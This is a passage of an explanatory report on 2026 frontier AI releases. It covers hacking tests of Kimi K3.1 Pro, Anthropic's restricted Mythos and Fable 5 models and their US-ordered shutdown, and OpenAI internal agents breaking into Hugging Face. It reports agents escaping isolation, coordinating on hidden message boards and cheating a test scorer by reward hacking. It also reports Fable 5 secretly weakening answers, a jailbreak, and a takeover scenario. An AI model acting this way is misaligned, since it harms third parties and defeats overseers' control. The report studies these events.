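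These results are encouraging, but it is uncertain how far they apply to K3.1 Pro. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and K3 is about 1,500 times as large. Medical texts are also easier to separate from other writing than hacking is from programming. Filtering may be more promising in biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Those sequences are easier to find and remove because they form a distinct category. But an agent with a web browser may be able to look up some of what its training left out.

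Filtering also hurts defenders. A host can give a security team a more capable version of its model and everyone else a restricted one, but a developer that publishes only a filtered model removes the skill for everybody, including people who want to test their own systems. Moonshot says open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that receives little attention.

### An outside test of the filtered model

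Moonshot's figures come from its own test, but AISI later ran K3.1 Pro through the three new simulated networks, where it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access because of its hacking ability. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. Neither could complete the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had done so.

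With so few attempts, these differences are too small to rank the two models. But the networks were better protected than the one in the July test. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first network had antivirus software on every machine and its weaker login methods disabled. Faisal also reports that AISI again switched off the closed model's safeguards but used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot served it. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. As in July, no human defenders were watching, and AISI cautioned that the results might not apply to a well-defended network.

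Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro matched, in AISI's test, a closed model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without restrictions. AISI could not tell how much the filtering helped because it did not have the unfiltered version, which might have done better.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Three months earlier, K3 had not managed a complete takeover in any of the 41 Chrome tasks. The tests differ, since a published fix gives an attacker a strong hint, but open-weight models had clearly become more useful for real attacks in the meantime.

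### Testing for the worst case before release

Testing a model as released can miss what other people will later get it to do. AISI acknowledged that its July estimates for open-weight models were probably slightly low because it had not tried to get the best performance from them. A determined attacker would try, and could also train the model further.

OpenAI tested for this in 2025, before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its researchers acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power and trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI published the original gpt-oss weights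 that August.

This kind of test suits an open release because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. It estimates how much harm someone could do with the model after removing its refusals and retraining it. Moonshot's comparison gives only a partial answer for K3.1 Pro. The unfiltered version's 90.5% score shows roughly what someone might reach by putting the missing material back, but not how much work that would take. The score is also not an upper limit, because Moonshot was not trying to build the best possible attacker.

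Even a careful worst-case test can go out of date. OpenAI could test gpt-oss only with the training methods and tools it had in 2025. If better ones later make the model more dangerous, OpenAI cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Anyone can download K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. Moonshot stores most of its 2.8 trillion weights as 4-bit numbers, which take up half a byte each, so the full set takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Holding that much requires eight datacenter chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each (1,400 ÷ 192 ≈ 7.3). Together the chips have 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves a little over 100 for keeping track of the text K3 is processing, up to a million fragments at a time.

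K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. Most of its parameters are divided into groups called experts, and the model selects 16 of the 896 experts for each fragment of text. K3 therefore takes much less computation to run than its size suggests. But the selection changes from one fragment to the next, so the computer needs quick access to all the experts. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of the weights.

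Eight chips are close to the minimum. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, because K3 runs more efficiently when its experts are spread over many chips with fast connections. That advice is for companies that serve many customers. A small group using the model only for itself could run it on a single large server and accept slower answers.

For a model of this size, "open" therefore means that many datacenters can run it, though hardly anyone can run it at home. Universities, governments and medium-sized companies can buy a suitable server, and others can rent one from a cloud provider, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2. Criminals can rent one too. The provider may know who is paying, but it does not normally see the requests sent to a customer's model. Checking the identity of customers who rent large servers would restore a small part of a host's control, but it would work everywhere only if every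 provider in every country did it.

People who lack the hardware to run K3 can also use a copy hosted by someone else. If even one company in a permissive country hosts K3 without refusals or filters, its customers need only an internet connection. The authorities could shut that service down, but another operator could start a new one from the same file.

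## Claude Mythos and Fable: limited access and a government shutdown

Anthropic kept the controls that Moonshot gave up by publishing K3. Between April and July 2026, the company used most of them on one family of models. It chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, sold a filtered successor to the public, and then switched that successor off for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the newest models |
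|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and a few chosen partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both off) |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |

### The organisations that got early access

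Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business; the chip and network companies Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

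Anthropic expected other developers to build models equally good at hacking soon, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It wanted the maintainers of important software to find and fix flaws in it before that happened. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted Anthropic's reasoning.

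The second group came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it had chosen about 200. It had consulted its partners and the US government, but an organisation it left out had nowhere else to get the model.

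### How large the jump was

A company can benefit from describing its product as too powerful to sell freely, so outside tests of Mythos Preview are important. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a test on the same simulated company network used for K3 in July, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. As in K3's test, the network had no defenders, so the result is limited evidence about well-protected networks.

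Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting one. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

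The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing funded a lot of extra searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability.

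Other observers were more certain, but they disagreed. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, describes finding unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims.

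The best evidence for IAPS's view comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which reported the comparison, did not say whether Mozilla had searched equally hard both times, so Epoch AI's uncertainty seems right. Epoch AI was more confident that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, partly because the model could check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it. This saves time for the people who review reports, and Glasswing soon ran short of reviewers.

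### More flaws than people could fix

While the partners were finding their 10,000 vulnerabilities, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) shows how few of the flaws in those projects had reached a repair:

| Stage for serious open-source flaws, 22 May | Number |
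|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the flaws without checking them first, because the maintainers had asked for them. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually have before a flaw becomes public.

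The backlog grew anyway. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a total of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic began shifting some of the checking to maintainers by letting them request scans and sort through the results themselves. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received 45 reports and went through 34 of them. He found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as minor.

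Poireault's article covers a critical count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, listed 7,349 of them in its public register and marked 217 as fixed, about 0.6% of the total. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the same data and found that the 0.6% figure makes the project look worse than it was. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and separately counted 629 of them, about one in eight, as repaired, including cases where maintainers never replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

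Garrity's doubts about severity are harder to dismiss. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's announcements of thousands of serious flaws therefore probably overstated the number, at least by the maintainers' standards.

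The value of the head start depended on who had to make the repairs. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably to Mythos 5 in AISI's test, became available for download in November, seven months after Glasswing began. Companies that own their code can repair it quickly. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool, which used a weaker public model, fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Open-source volunteers still had thousands of unrepaired reports when K3.1 Pro came out. Giving everyone Mythos Preview in April would have sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities, which volunteers already couldn't repair fast enough. It might also have helped them write repairs, as it was helping many Glasswing partners, but attackers would have had it too.

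### Fable 5 and its filters

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a Mythos-class model and that, to its knowledge, nobody else did either. A week later it put a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, on general release. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, but it has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. US and British government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards.

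When one of Fable 5's filters stops a request about hacking or biology, the customer sees a notice and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys customers, but it makes the filters harder to defeat, because a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards) will often get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate such attempts.

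According to Anthropic's early data, reported by Fortune, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. The filters caught a much larger share of some kinds of work, as Moonshot found in its programming tests.

Hosting made this release possible because Anthropic could offer the same weights to the public behind filters and to chosen defenders with fewer filters. It could also change the filters later without retraining the model or asking customers to install anything.

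### Secretly weakened answers

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. According to the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with requests that seemed to involve developing frontier AI models, without telling the customer. One example is building the infrastructure to train large models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

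Researchers who normally disagree about openness all objected to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard said Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same.

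Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy about a day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust, because people can probe it for ways around it. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and catch fewer innocent requests, which had let it launch sooner. From then on, Opus 4.8 would openly answer the requests that the filter stopped, as it did for hacking and biology.

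The change ended the deception but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop. It did not address Howard's complaint, because customers still had to do this kind of research with a weaker model while Anthropic set the rules for its own staff. Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic's mistake was to assume "the decision was theirs to make". He wants a shared research centre with frontier-scale computing.

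The public learned of the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it. A customer who gets a poor answer cannot easily tell whether the host weakened it or the model did badly, since nobody outside the company has an unrestricted copy to compare it with. A developer could also train an open-weight model to perform badly on certain subjects. But that behaviour would be in the file everyone downloads, where researchers could look for it and try to train it out. The developer also could not add it later to copies people already had.

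### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive, an order that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

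Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone the same day because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government cited national security. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. It had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

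Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading company could release models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

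Anthropic later tested how much the Amazon technique added. It found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also reports that CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On this evidence the danger was small, although the government has not published its own case in comparable detail.

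Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A political motive for the order is hard to rule out because the government does not have to publish its reasons, though these disputes do not prove one.

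### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding.

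Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and assign staff to joint projects. These commitments were voluntary, but Anthropic made them while asking the government to restore its newest product.

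Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero for added ability. An agreed scale would have given both sides a way to argue about whether the government's response in June was proportionate, though it would not have stopped the government from acting.

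In a similar case, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners before wider release, the German broadcaster DW reports. Anthropic had introduced staged access as its own precaution in April, and by July the US government was using the same approach.

### What recall can achieve

Anthropic's suspension showed that a host can withdraw a frontier model from all its customers within a day. The host can then repair the safeguards and restore the same model, as Anthropic did after 19 days. No order could withdraw K3 in this way once other people had downloaded it. If testers had found a universal jailbreak that gave anyone Mythos 5's hacking abilities, a quick recall could have prevented a great deal of damage.

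A recall still has to come in time, because it cannot take back exploits or working code that customers have already obtained. It also removes a danger only if people cannot get the same ability elsewhere. By Anthropic's account, people could already do everything in the Amazon report with other models, so the suspension gave little protection. Recalling an older hosted model does less good as more open-weight models reach its level.

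The harm was clearer than the benefit. Anthropic wrote that the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A business could lose the service even if its whole staff was American. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might not know which of their internal tools depended on the suspended models, especially where software switched automatically to the newest version. Most customers could use Opus 4.8 instead, but they had no say in the decision and no notice of it. An open-weight model running on a customer's own server would have kept working. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries watching the US government cut off access have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers.

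The suspension also changed who decided which defenders got the strongest tool. In April Anthropic had chosen them by its own criteria. For the last days of June the government decided who could have Mythos 5, and at first it approved only American organisations, while foreign Glasswing partners waited. A water company outside the United States depended first on Anthropic's judgment and then on the American government's permission. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply to. Applications are fairer than invitations, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

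### The weights during the suspension

The suspension ended customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic must have kept the weights, because it restored the same models less than three weeks later.

It is less clear whether Anthropic kept using the models itself. The order, as Anthropic described it, covered foreign employees but not American ones, so American staff were free to continue. Anthropic's 12 June statement refers to removing access for "all users" in one place and "all our customers" in another. Neither that statement nor the 30 June one mentions use by American employees.

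Anthropic seems likely to have made some internal use of the models during the suspension. The strongest evidence is that it trained the new filter, measured how often the filter stopped the Amazon technique, and worked with government testers on the safeguards during that time. Engineers would normally run the model for this work, but they can also test a filter on stored requests and answers. Anthropic's account does not prove that it used the models internally, or show whether staff also used them for ordinary work.

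If American staff kept using Fable 5, it was close to an internal-only model for those 19 days. The order could keep hostile customers away from it, but did not limit what Anthropic's American employees, or the agents they ran, could do with it.

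## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's internal agents

The order against Fable 5 restricted who outside the company could use the model, but in July 2026 the danger came from agents OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, the public site for sharing models, between 11 and 13 July.

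OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. A small number of staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

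OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It also didn't give the agents the instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds, and the monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same test. This case fits Kwon and Casper's observation that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones.

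### From a stuck task to a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. On 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could read it, and within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

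The agents also organised themselves. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other private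 data.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". No agent told a human about the hacking or cheating, although Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that the investigators found between three and six that briefly considered it.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

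Early accounts, such as Fortune's (2026) in July, said the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the attackers had a different reason for breaking in. The agents had worked out on the first night how to compute the flags, but they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw to get the flag.

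For many agents that was impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show how it worked. They did not realize that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, and that they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

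The habit of cheating came partly from training. In one reinforcement-learning task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents that spent more computation on reasoning were also more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI had given some agents far more computation than its customers can use.

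### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the ExploitGym agents; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that an internal service has been compromised, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
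| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out of its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the Hugging Face attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face identified the attack before OpenAI, whose models were carrying it out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it learned that its own models were responsible. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI asked Hugging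 Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI might have traced the break-in even if Hugging Face had missed it, because the alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI. But staff had seen parts of the problem since May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. In responding to the outage, OpenAI removed the board without recognising what it was, and the agents built another within days.

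Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. Khlaaf thinks talk of rogue AI lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its models are. The ignored warnings support much of this criticism, but ordinary good practice may not have been enough, because the agents found and used several previously unknown flaws. Carelessness by the operator also does not rule out a misaligned model, and OpenAI seems to have had both problems.

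The public learned about another of these message boards only because outsiders found it. According to The Next Web, two researchers searching the web in late August found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on a German-language site for programmers. In May the agents had used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around restrictions. OpenAI had known for weeks without announcing it. Outsiders could find these edits because the site was public, but they could not have searched OpenAI's own systems for a message board in the same way.

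### Six days of outside investigation

OpenAI did let outside researchers into its offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

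The investigators received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It therefore did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, or what the agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July. The investigators couldn't run the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had lost access too. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the model. The investigators say that, apart from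 the cuts they describe in the report, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, objects to the investigation's short time and narrow scope, and wants a regulator that can force companies to hand over evidence. Kahn also cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. But the investigators called the arrangement an "excellent precedent". They acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to consider this.

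*OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of words and word fragments. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. The rough numbers of agents and messages in the attack are probably more reliable than the account of the attacking agents' motives, which depended more on the model's choice of examples.

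METR had asked for more than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says a thorough inquiry must, among other things, be able to run the models involved and search their training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already found the problem across the major developers, with 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

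### OpenAI's reply and planned changes

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic's own models had acted without permission during security tests, and Kahn reports that the company responded by temporarily stopping high-risk evaluations and some reinforcement learning.

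OpenAI is also separating its test machines more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. In training, it plans to reward models for stopping when a task is broken and to teach them not to trust instructions from agents they have no authority to work with.

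OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The method also depends on models writing down what they intend to do. Kahn doubts it because Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the AI agents analysing the transcripts often missed key details. However, a monitor only has to flag one alarming action, which is easier than reconstructing the whole attack.

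On 27 June the alert worked but the staff on call let the test continue, so a better monitor would not have helped. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts addresses that decision more directly. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who has the authority to stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

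### Loss of control inside and outside a datacenter

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the research model's weights stayed in the datacenter, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face. Keeping future models internal, an option Mills reports staff debating, would not by itself prevent a similar break-in, because OpenAI had never planned to release the research model.

The agents benefited from being inside a large AI company. OpenAI supplied the computing power to run tens of thousands of them at once, some for days. Because they shared internal services, an agent that got stuck could find others to work with. The company's systems also held more valuable credentials than a typical customer's would. After the attack on Hugging Face, the remaining agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of research machines. The same day,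 agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's upcoming Astra, found access codes that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal service.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, fears a larger version of this. In an essay quoted by Platformer, Cotra describes agents that secretly keep copies of themselves running inside the company, weaken its monitoring, and recruit each more capable model as the company trains it. Cotra considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and expected agents to be able to set up such a hidden operation within about six months. This is one expert's judgment and cannot be measured, but the danger Cotra describes is greater inside a leading developer than anywhere else, because the developer's machines hold the next model as well as the current one.

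Inside the company, though, one operator could stop everything. On 20 July OpenAI ended the ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down and their weights locked away, but on 29 July it found and stopped one version it had missed. An operator can do this only if it notices the problem and still controls its own machines. On 12 July, before OpenAI understood what was happening, many of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all the main organisers of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but could not find out what. If so, part of the attack may have ended by luck.

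If OpenAI had published the same model, most copies would have had less computing power, fewer credentials and fewer other agents to work with, as when a company runs a handful of agents on a rented server. The agents with the most computing power did the most damage in July, so many of these copies might never have done as much. If one did escape its limits, as Kimi K3 did, an operator who was watching could shut it down quickly.

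But no one could shut down all the copies. Suppose 1,000 organisations run a published model and its developer discovers that it tends to break into other companies' systems. If 99% stop using it, ten will still be running it, and the developer can't stop them. Some operators may not hear the warning, and others may want a model that behaves this way. Agents run by different organisations could also find one another through a message board on a public website, like the German-language wiki.

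Publication also makes it easier for a model to escape its operator. To run itself elsewhere, a confined model would first have to steal its weights from its developer, whereas an open-weight model could download them and would then need only a large enough server. Confinement therefore adds an obstacle, although the July agents got past several of OpenAI's other controls.

A developer that keeps its models private therefore has to watch its own agents closely, because a failure can involve the most capable models and a great deal of computing power before anyone outside knows, while a developer that publishes a model has to find any misalignment before release. OpenAI expects open models to soon have abilities comparable to those in the July incident. People could then also use them to organise such attacks on purpose, with no misalignment involved.

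### Agents that wanted a test score

OpenAI's shutdown of the agents is weak evidence that it could stop a model trying to escape permanently. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and they drew attention by generating so much activity that they crashed an internal service. A model trying to escape would have reason to avoid attention and to copy its weights before anyone became suspicious.

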